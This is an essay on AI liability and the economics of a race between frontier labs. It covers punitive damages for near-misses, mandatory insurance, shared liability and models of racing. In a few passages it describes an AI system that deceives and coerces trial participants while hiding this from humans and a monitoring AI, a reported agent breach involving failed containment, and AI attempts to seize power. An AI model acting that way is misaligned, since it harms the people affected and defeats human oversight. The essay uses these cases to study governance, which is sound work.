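Gabriel Weil accepts that an AI leader risks his own life too, but he thinks one life is too small a share of the loss to make anyone careful enough. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that a person who destroys the world also kills himself, but that this is "not as bad" as killing eight billion people and ending all future civilization. Most of the harm falls on others, and the leader has no selfish reason to count it unless the law makes him pay.

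Weil's example is a company with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. American regulators value each life that a rule saves at roughly $10 million. At that value, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $82 quadrillion, so a one in a million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $82 billion. The company's expected gain is only $50 billion, so the risk isn't worth taking for the world as a whole. But for the company's leader, the risk to his own life is an expected loss of only $10, or $10,000 if he valued his life a thousand times as highly as regulators do.

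The odds that Amodei and Musk have given are more than 100,000 times higher than one in a million. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that many people put the probability of doom above 10 percent, Weil asked whether they meant the risk from a specific system. A leader who thought his own next model had a 10 percent chance of killing him would have a strong selfish reason to stop. The $10 million figure would understate that reason, because regulators derive the figure from how people treat very small risks. But if he thinks his company adds only a little to a danger that exists anyway, fear for his own life gives him little reason to hold back, and the threat of damages could add substantially to it.

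### Charging for the catastrophe that almost happened

Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting them earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't find enough willing volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it hides this from the humans in charge and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants fall ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each. The company can easily pay the $10 million, but the system might have done much more damage if it had been more patient or had a more ambitious goal than finishing the trial.

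When the patients sue, the court first decides whether the company owes them anything. Weil wants strict liability here because courts consider only narrow questions in negligence cases. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether his trip was worth the risk or whether he needed such a heavy car. Patients who sued for negligence would likewise have to name a reasonable precaution that the company skipped, and current law doesn't count declining to build the system as one. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category to which strict liability already applies.

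He doesn't expect courts to do this by default. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thinks it unlikely under current law if judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Calo believes negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, though it would have less influence on whether they build a system at all.

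If the company is liable, the jury then estimates how likely a catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done. Experts for each side testify about how a reasonable person with the company's information would have judged the risk when the company trained or deployed the system. Suppose the jury estimates a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. It then awards the expected harm, $2 billion, as punitive damages, or $20 million for each of the hundred patients. Weil acknowledges that current law is an obstacle, since it generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness and courts dislike awards so much larger than the injury. He thinks legislators are more likely than judges to change this.

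A formula for each plaintiff's share comes from Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause and that people could sue over. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If halving the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve that risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10 percent, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all the harms people could sue over. The last fraction therefore assigns more of the charge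 to accidents that share their causes with a catastrophe. For example, an agent that escaped from a test would probably cost its developer far more than a chatbot that libeled somebody.

In the podcast, Weil supposes that a system which caused a modest accident also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is:

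1/10,000 × 1 million deaths × $10 million = $1 billion

1/1,000,000 × 8.2 billion deaths × $10 million = $82 billion

The company would owe $83 billion in punitive damages, almost all of it for the less likely event. A jury would award less under today's rules, because damages for a death usually leave out the value of the life to the person who died. Weil wants to change that rule too.

But $83 billion is the right charge only if the company was certain to cause a near-miss accident that somebody could sue over. Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If the chance of such an accident was 10 percent, an $83 billion award would cost the company only $8.3 billion on average. The award would have to be $830 billion for the average to reach $83 billion.

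Weil's examples leave this step out. The award in the clinical trial case is $2 billion no matter how likely the trial was to go wrong. His formula can make this correction if C<sub>T</sub> is the harm expected in advance, because a small expected harm makes the first fraction large. But he also suggests that juries estimate C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction.

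An award of $830 billion is also far more than any developer could pay. The table shows the effect on a company that could pay at most $131 billion, the figure for Anthropic's cash.

**What a company would expect to pay for $83 billion of expected harm**

| Chance of a near-miss | Award needed | Average payment with unlimited funds | Average payment with $131 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $83 billion | $83 billion | $83 billion |
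| 50% | $166 billion | $83 billion | $65.5 billion |
| 10% | $830 billion | $83 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 1% | $8.3 trillion | $83 billion | $1.3 billion |

An average cost of $13.1 billion is still a good reason to spend heavily on safety. It is much more than the few dollars the leader might assign to the risk to himself, but less than a sixth of the harm his company risks causing.

### Catastrophes that give no warning

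Weil's remedy doesn't need many accidents to work. If a legislature set the rules in advance and companies believed that a near-miss was likely to come before a catastrophe, they might take enough care to avoid ever paying. He concedes that developers and their insurers could rationally take far too much risk if they were confident that near-misses were rare.

Filan suspected that the most capable systems would either behave well or do something terrible without getting caught. Weil replied that a dangerous system might try to seize power and fail, or might care so much about one narrow task that it didn't mind getting caught. His reply gets some support from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the breach involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment,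 as the gravest scenarios would. So near-misses do happen, but one breach isn't enough to know whether every route to catastrophe would produce a near-miss first.

A company might also prevent the near-misses that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe itself less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls this a potential Goodhart problem, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. The company with $131 billion would have a strong incentive to do this. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent chance of a near-miss and an average bill of $13.1 billion. If it made a catastrophe ten times less likely without changing the chance of a near-miss, its bill would fall to $8.3 billion. If it instead made near-misses ten times less likely and did nothing about the catastrophe,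 its bill would fall to $1.3 billion, which is more than twice the saving.

Weil answers that juries should give a lot of weight to whether the same precautions would have prevented both the accident and the catastrophe. This would help them choose the right cases to punish, but not if the company had already eliminated those cases or couldn't pay the award. Weil says there is no strong reason to expect near-misses to be missing or hidden, but he would want other policies if they were.

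Some dangers would escape liability even if there were many near-misses. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the new competition by carelessly releasing a product that hurts people. Meta has added to the risk, but no court would plausibly make it pay.

### Insurers can disagree with the leader

A leader who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe won't expect to pay for one under any liability rule. In the podcast, Filan asked how much of the danger comes from developers who misjudge the risk. Weil called that a fair critique and gave LeCun as an example. His solution is to require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' capabilities become more dangerous. A company that couldn't find an affordable policy couldn't deploy its system, so a leader who thought the risk was low would have to convince an insurer, which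 would lose money if he were wrong.

Suppose the leader puts the chance of a $10 billion claim at 1 in 10,000 a year. Without insurance, he would spend at most $1 million a year to prevent it. An insurer that puts the chance at 1 in 100 will charge at least $100 million a year. If he can show the insurer test results that halve its estimate, he saves $50 million a year, even if he thinks the exercise is absurd. Under liability alone, his incentive to reduce the risk depends on his own estimate of it, but insurance makes that incentive depend on the insurer's estimate.

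Insurers would have this reason to be careful only if developers were liable. If victims can't win damages from a developer, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to inspect anything. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticize California's advisers for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

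Insurance also has to be compulsory, because a company gains little by insuring against a judgment it couldn't pay anyway. Weil prefers compulsory insurance to proposals that would let developers choose and pay their own safety auditors. He compares those auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business by grading leniently. An insurer that was too lenient with a developer would have to pay the resulting claims itself.

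Insurance premiums can deter only risks of losses the insurer could cover. Weil says current policies cover at most around $10 billion, or about a thousand deaths valued at $10 million each. An insurer, like the developer, can't pay damages beyond its own capital, and Weil doubts that the most extreme risks would affect the premium at all. He argues that pricing the smaller risks would still help, because tighter security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents guard against both ordinary losses and catastrophes.

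The think tank CSIS is less confident that insurers can judge the risk. According to its *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see which models their customers run, or whether the safety controls those customers claim to have exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify such claims. This is a serious problem for an insurer with thousands of business customers, but perhaps less so for one that covers five frontier developers and can send engineers to each.

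Nuclear insurers already work this way. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers power plants against claims from the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. It was already insuring plant operators when Three Mile Island melted down. Trout notes that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurer.

Investors could also provide a useful second opinion. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a fund, and the developer would pay them a yearly return that rose if independent assessors marked down its safety practices. If a defined disaster struck, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Reti and Weil estimate that a developer would pay 10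 to 14 percent of the fund each year, and that the first bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million in total. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the $83 billion in Weil's example.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a compulsory fee for the risks that no private investor or insurer will take, in proportion to the risk each developer creates. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Developers would owe the fee whether or not a near-miss happened, which avoids the main weakness of punitive damages. But Weil doubts that anyone can measure a system's risk well enough in advance to tax it, and he expects a jury to know more after something has gone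 wrong.

### Why every developer would have to buy the insurance

A company that moves staff and computing power from new products to the study of rare disasters risks falling behind its rivals. Trout thinks this pressure is especially strong for unprofitable startups, because their investors may pull out if growth stalls. The leaders of these startups have more reason to fear stalled growth than a lawsuit over an unlikely catastrophe.

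An insurance mandate changes this because rivals have to meet an insurer's minimum standards too. Insurers also don't sell AI models, so they can pay for safety research without falling behind in AI development. Trout expects a mandate to work badly if it covers many small harms, requires only about $100 million of coverage and allows long lists of exclusions. Insurers would then compete for customers and learn from claims as they came in, which is reasonable for pricing chatbot errors but wouldn't prepare them for a catastrophe.

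The law would also have to stop large companies from insuring themselves. Trout expects Google and Microsoft to use pure captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company) if the law allows it. A captive answers to the same leader whose judgment the insurance was meant to check. In 2024 Weil was willing to let developers self-insure if their investors gave them enough spare capital. Having to ask investors for that money might restrain a startup, but a company with plenty of cash wouldn't need to.

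Trout's preferred design, a single specialized insurer for the whole industry, could also go wrong under negligence law. Courts usually judge whether a company was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every developer could limit its payouts by keeping the industry's standard low, and would have less reason to fund research that might raise that standard. If Calo is right that American courts will stick to negligence, such an insurer would probably make the most careless developers catch up with the others but might do little to make the best ones safer.

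### Making rivals pay

A law could also give competitors a financial interest in each other's safety. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes requiring the other frontier developers to pay whatever damages a bankrupt one could not. Suppose a company causes $500 billion of harm and can pay $100 billion before it fails. Its rivals would divide the remaining $400 billion in proportion to the risk each posed. A rival with a quarter of the rivals' total risk would owe $100 billion for harm it did not cause.

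Rivals would therefore have a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common precautions. They also understand the technology better than regulators do. A chief executive who thought a competitor was reckless could no longer treat a disaster there as mainly the competitor's problem. The company at fault would have little reason to take less care, because it would have to spend everything it had before anyone else paid.

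Friedman suggests that regulators could estimate each company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These inputs are easy to check, but they measure a company's size better than its caution. A large, cautious developer might owe more than a small, careless one, and could lower its share more easily by shrinking than by improving its safety. Friedman also concedes that the scheme would lose its effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

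The American nuclear industry has had a similar arrangement since 1975, when Congress made reactor operators contribute to the cost of a major accident at anyone's plant. Trout points out that the operators didn't form an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The possibility of a future bill was apparently too remote to change much. They then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and an insurer that they own jointly. The insurer now uses the institute's inspections to set premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more every year.

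Weil now supports adopting this part of the nuclear system for harms too large to insure. In 2024 he rejected the system as a model for AI because it also capped what operators had to pay.

### Who can overrule a founder?

Outsiders can restrain a founder only if they have some power over him, and at several companies they have little. Mark Zuckerberg holds special shares that give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him however much they fear a lawsuit. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, so they could overrule its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and outvote all the other shareholders combined.

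OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days. Nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's biggest backer, had offered to hire them. Most of the directors who had voted him out then lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't keep him out without the support of the employees and Microsoft.

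Those people had a financial interest in the outcome. Many employees would soon be able to sell their stakes in OpenAI, which would have been worthless if the company collapsed. This gave them a reason to support Altman, because removing him threatened the company. If they had believed that keeping him exposed it to a ruinous judgment, they might have had the same reason to support the board. Liability could influence a founder in this way even if he didn't care about money, but nobody has yet seen this happen at a frontier developer.

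Some overseers have formal power without a financial stake. In 2024 OpenAI gave its safety committee, which Christiano has since joined, the authority to delay a release. Anthropic created a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. These people would probably care less about damages than about the danger itself, so they are a check on founders, but liability would have little effect through them.

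Shareholders may even want more risk than the founder. They can lose no more than they invested, while a successful gamble could make them many times that sum. Trout describes the backers of AI startups as pressing for rapid growth. Lenders have more reason for caution because the most they can get is repayment with interest. But a lender with a claim on particular assets, such as a data center's chips, usually gets paid from those assets before accident victims do, so the prospect of a large judgment may not worry it much.

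In the nuclear industry, outsiders have forced out executives over safety. Trout recounts that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute had no vote at the company, but its leak was a serious threat because the commission could revoke the owner's license.

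Compulsory insurance would rely on the same kind of power. Even with enough votes to overrule every other Meta shareholder, Zuckerberg could not lawfully release a model that no insurer would cover. A founder's control is therefore a good reason to doubt that boards and shareholders will pressure him over liability, but it is a much weaker objection to an insurance mandate that bars captive insurers and that the government enforces.

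## The view that leaders race because stopping alone would change little

An insurance mandate would bind every developer at once, and AI leaders often suggest that only a rule that does so could slow them down. They argue that a company that stopped alone would lose its place to a rival, and the world would face about as much risk as before. Some add that AI's benefits would justify the risk even if they had no rivals.

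A leader who believes that stopping alone would change little may keep developing AI even if he puts the odds of catastrophe high. His choice to continue is weak evidence of how he would respond to damages that only his company had to pay.

### The leaders' own reasons

Amodei told CNN in September 2026 that if the industry went too slowly and the wrong people took charge of AI, the probability of things going wrong would be "very high," according to NDTV Profit. He was also asking the industry to slow down, so he evidently thinks there is a safer speed between the current pace and too slow, and that the companies have to choose it together. In a January 2026 essay, he called the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable," as Axios reported, and described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap," according to Quartz.

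Hassabis's view comes secondhand from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and gave pretrial testimony in December 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell as saying that Hassabis had voiced concerns similar to his own, "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of." Russell was paraphrasing, perhaps loosely. He also listed Hassabis and Pichai among experts who put the risk of extinction in the range of 25 percent, though neither man has publicly given a figure. Pichai had described the problem in terms similar to Hassabis's in March 2023, when he called a proposed pause in AI development "sort of a collective action problem," according to Fortune (2023), meaning that everyone might gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to.

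Altman made the argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI," in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get startup-like pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. The race was therefore one of his original reasons for starting a company.

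Musk feared the same rival. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) He later tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, arguing that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google. Even then, he thought the chance of counterbalancing Google was small but not zero, according to Fortune (2024).

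In March 2023 Musk signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development, but he launched xAI less than six months later, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. On launch day he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He had decided to "grow an AI in a good way" instead, NBC San Diego reported.

His reasoning had changed by July 2026. He still told The Economist that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to, MyJoyOnline reported. But when the interviewer reminded him of his 10 to 20 percent estimate, he said that perhaps people shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all," according to a transcript from CEO Interviews. A law that slowed every company would have met the objection he raised in 2023, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the whole world should keep going.

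### A race between two companies

An example with invented numbers shows how two companies could both race even though each would prefer that neither did. Suppose each company can either race ahead or wait for safety research to catch up, and each would lose 20 in a catastrophe. A company's net result is its market gain minus its expected loss from a catastrophe.

**Two companies that can wait or race**

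| | What each company gains | Chance of catastrophe | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 each | 5% | 4 each |
| One races | 9 for the racer, 1 for the other | 9% | 7.2 for the racer, −0.8 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 15% | 2 each |

If its rival waits, a company nets 7.2 by racing and 4 by waiting. If its rival races, the company nets 2 by racing and loses 0.8 by waiting. Racing is better either way, so both companies race. Each then nets half of what it would have if both had waited, and the risk is three times as high.

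Suppose the head of one of these companies says that stopping alone would change little. If the total risk is 15 percent and would still be 9 percent without him, he adds six percentage points, which is substantial. But his own company's expected loss from that added risk is only 1.2 (0.06 × 20), while by stopping it would give up gains of 4. He would race even if he knew exactly how much danger he was adding, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

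If racing added 3.3 to a company's expected liability, racing against a rival that waits would net 3.9, less than the 4 from waiting. Racing against a rival that also races would net −1.3, less than the −0.8 from waiting. Both companies would therefore wait, and neither would incur the added liability. Any added liability above 3.2 would have this effect. Between 2.8 and 3.2, a company would race only if its rival waited, so one would race and the other would wait.

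If the law charged only one of them, the other would still race. The company facing the charge would wait, and its result would drop from a gain of 2 to a loss of 0.8. Its chief executive could fairly complain that the law had given his rival the market. The law would still have reduced the risk from 15 to 9 percent, but the risk could rise again if a third company took his company's place.

A charge of 3.2 may be hard to impose. If a company paid damages only after a catastrophe, a lone racer with a 9 percent chance of causing one would have to owe about 36 for its expected liability to reach 3.2. That is nearly twice the 20 it would lose anyway, and if that 20 is everything the company has, it would have nothing left to pay with. Insurance premiums and damages for near-misses avoid this problem because the company pays them while it still has money.

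The legal standard also affects the size of the charge, because 3.2 is how much more a company would expect to pay if it raced than if it waited. Under strict liability, a company that waited would still pay for any harm it caused, so its total expected liability if it raced would have to be more than 3.2. Under negligence, a careful company that waited would owe nothing. But, as Weil points out, courts don't currently treat the decision to build a system as a failure to take care, so a company that raced might owe nothing either.

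### Why a shared danger may not slow anyone

According to ordinary investment theory, the more a company could lose on an irreversible project, the stronger its case for delaying it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this reasoning fails in a race to AGI because a catastrophe would hit both the winner and the loser.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a catastrophe would cost each company D and has probability p no matter who builds AGI first. Leaving catastrophe aside, let W be a company's payoff if it wins the race and F its payoff if it loses. The company then expects to net W − pD if it wins and F − pD if it loses, so the advantage of winning is W − F, however large p and D are. A leader could raise his p(doom) from 10 to 50 percent and have the same reason to race.

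Damages don't cancel out if only the company that caused the harm has to pay them. If the winner expects to pay L, its advantage falls to W − F − L. So a leader who ignores a danger he shares with his rivals might still respond to damages that only his company would pay. Friedman's proposal to make rivals cover a bankrupt developer's damages would restore some of the cancellation, because a company could then owe money even if it lost the race.

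The shared danger cancels out completely in a company's decision to race only if the risk is the same whoever builds AGI. In the two-company example, a second company joining the race raises the risk from 9 to 15 percent, so some of the danger still counts against racing.

### How far would competitors cut safety?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this question two years before OpenAI was founded. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

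A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, but at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is close to how Musk wrote about DeepMind in 2016.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

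s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take complete precautions if the formula gives a number above 1. The table uses this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with μ set to 1.

**Chance of disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* when μ is 1**

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
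|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does. Teams' knowledge of how they compare with their rivals also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a strong team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead.

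Adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The most capable team wins in every version of the model, as it would if every team took complete precautions. The teams' corner-cutting therefore makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it. This is a problem for a leader who says he has to race to keep the wrong people from winning. He could reply that he might lose if he alone were careful, which is true in the model.

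Armstrong and colleagues don't include liability, but we can add a payment, L, that a team owes if its own AI causes a disaster. For teams that know nothing about capabilities, the balance becomes:

s = [L + μ(1 + L) / n] / (e + L)

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, a payment equal to the value of success (L = 1) cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 30 percent. But this works only if every team expects to pay and the courts survive the disaster.

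### What newer models add

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that companies may hold back even without a law. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a steady, slower pace. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leading firm can do better by pausing on its own until safety research or its rival catches up. For risks in between, either outcome is possible, so a firm may race only because it expects the other to.

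The firms' strategy of restraint requires a yearly hazard of at least (1 − g) × (α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits would grow if they raced. The threshold rises in proportion to that growth rate. If profits would grow by 10 percent a year and safety research moved at half of top speed, the hazard would have to reach 5 percent a year.

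Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses, and liability is one way to make them do so. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference a common rule could make. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs compete, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule held all three to the pace that maximizes their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about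 4 percent.

In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. This supports a modest version of the leaders' argument. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the competition until the labs raced at the assumed speed. The results therefore can't show whether competition drives the real companies.

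Gan also separates two causes of the extra danger. Each lab wants to win the market, and each ignores most of the risk it creates for the others. Averaged over the two orders of removing these causes, competition for the market accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, and the ignored risk accounts for 35 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the shares would be 44 and 56 percent. Liability would act most directly on the ignored risk. It could also offset some of the incentive to win the market if it charged labs for harm to the public as well, which Gan leaves out of the labs' payoffs.

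The behavior a liability law encourages matters as much as the amount companies must pay. In Gan's model, if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe from racing would still be 53.6 percent. A liability rule that led companies to hire more safety staff but not to slow down might likewise leave much of the danger.

Experiments suggest that a company falling behind may be the hardest to restrain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game responded to their opponent's last move and their own position, and those behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices.

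*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game, in which a safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and players who make unsafe moves risk losing everything at the end. That loss falls only on the player who took the risk, so it resembles a ruinous court judgment more than extinction. However, players in an experiment have far less to lose than a company does.

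### What success might be worth

Musk's remark about the stop button depends on the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for them. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by a rate g each year but also has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the cost is 6 percent of consumption and the benefit is 10 percent, so society should continue.

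Society should stop once people are so rich that v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), society should continue for 40 years. There would be a one in three chance that everyone died, and otherwise people would be 55 times richer. If well-being has an upper limit and approaches it fairly quickly, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With a yearly risk of 2 percent, it shouldn't start in either case. Jones says these yearly risks are made up.

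In a second version of the model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. A higher risk-aversion value means that people lose interest in extra consumption sooner.

**The largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking, according to Jones**

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
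|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10 percent growth does. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies much more, because people never tire of staying alive in the way they tire of extra goods. A 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe would be far too great a risk to take for wealth, but acceptable for such long lives. So Musk would have a better case if he talked about curing diseases instead of abundance.

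Wealth is an especially poor reason for the leaders to race. Jones observes that rich people should be less willing to take this gamble, since they gain little from more consumption and have a good life to lose. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes 100 times as much as the average American should refuse 10 percent growth if the risk of extinction exceeds about 1 in 7,000 a year. If the leaders are behaving rationally, they must want something else, such as longer lives, benefits for other people or a place in history.

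Jones's calculations compare using AI with never using it, though he acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can be reduced. A later extension of his model, posted online as *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, includes the option of a pause. A correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Jones's own figures strongly support waiting. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, an extra 0.5 percent of the population would die during a year's delay. He treats a 0.5 percent chance of extinction as equally bad. Leaving aside lost growth, the delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. A leader who puts the risk at 10 percent could reject the delay only if he thought an extra year of safety work would remove less than a twentieth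 of that risk, or that rivals would use the year to overtake him.

Growth might eventually pay for more safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) recounts an earlier result that people spend more on safety as they recognize the mounting danger, which eventually lowers the risk unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents that spending. An AI race could be such a coordination failure.

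Jones also assumes that one decision-maker weighs everyone's interests, but a few companies are choosing for billions of people who haven't agreed to the risk. Russell testified that humanity would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year. With v at 6 and growth of 10 percent, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula is 1.7 percent a year, more than a million times as high.

The expected benefits raise a fair objection to strict liability. A company that cured cancer would collect only part of what the cure was worth, because patients and their families would enjoy the rest. If it also had to pay for all the harm it caused, it might abandon a project whose benefits to society justified the risk. It may be better to pay companies more for cures than to excuse them from damages, because excusing them would reward careless and careful developers alike.

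### Each company can say its rivals are worse

Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and Musk feared that Hassabis would become a dictator. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as racing each other by July 2023 because both thought AI could wipe out humanity. Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit, though xAI is also a business. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about its "safety card," an informal name for a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

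Each of these companies has a reason to believe that it is the safest, but only one can be right. Competition may also favor the leaders who are most mistaken. Trout lists the winner's curse among the problems of a young industry full of startups. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the prize is worth. Similarly, the founder who most overestimates how safely he can build AI may be the one who goes ahead fastest.

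A founder who joins the race to make it safer may also speed it up. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent when enmity and μ are both 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. Fortune reported that Kyle Kosic, an early xAI employee, defended new competition because he thought the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities." He may be right about that danger, but an extra competitor could reduce it while making an accident more likely.

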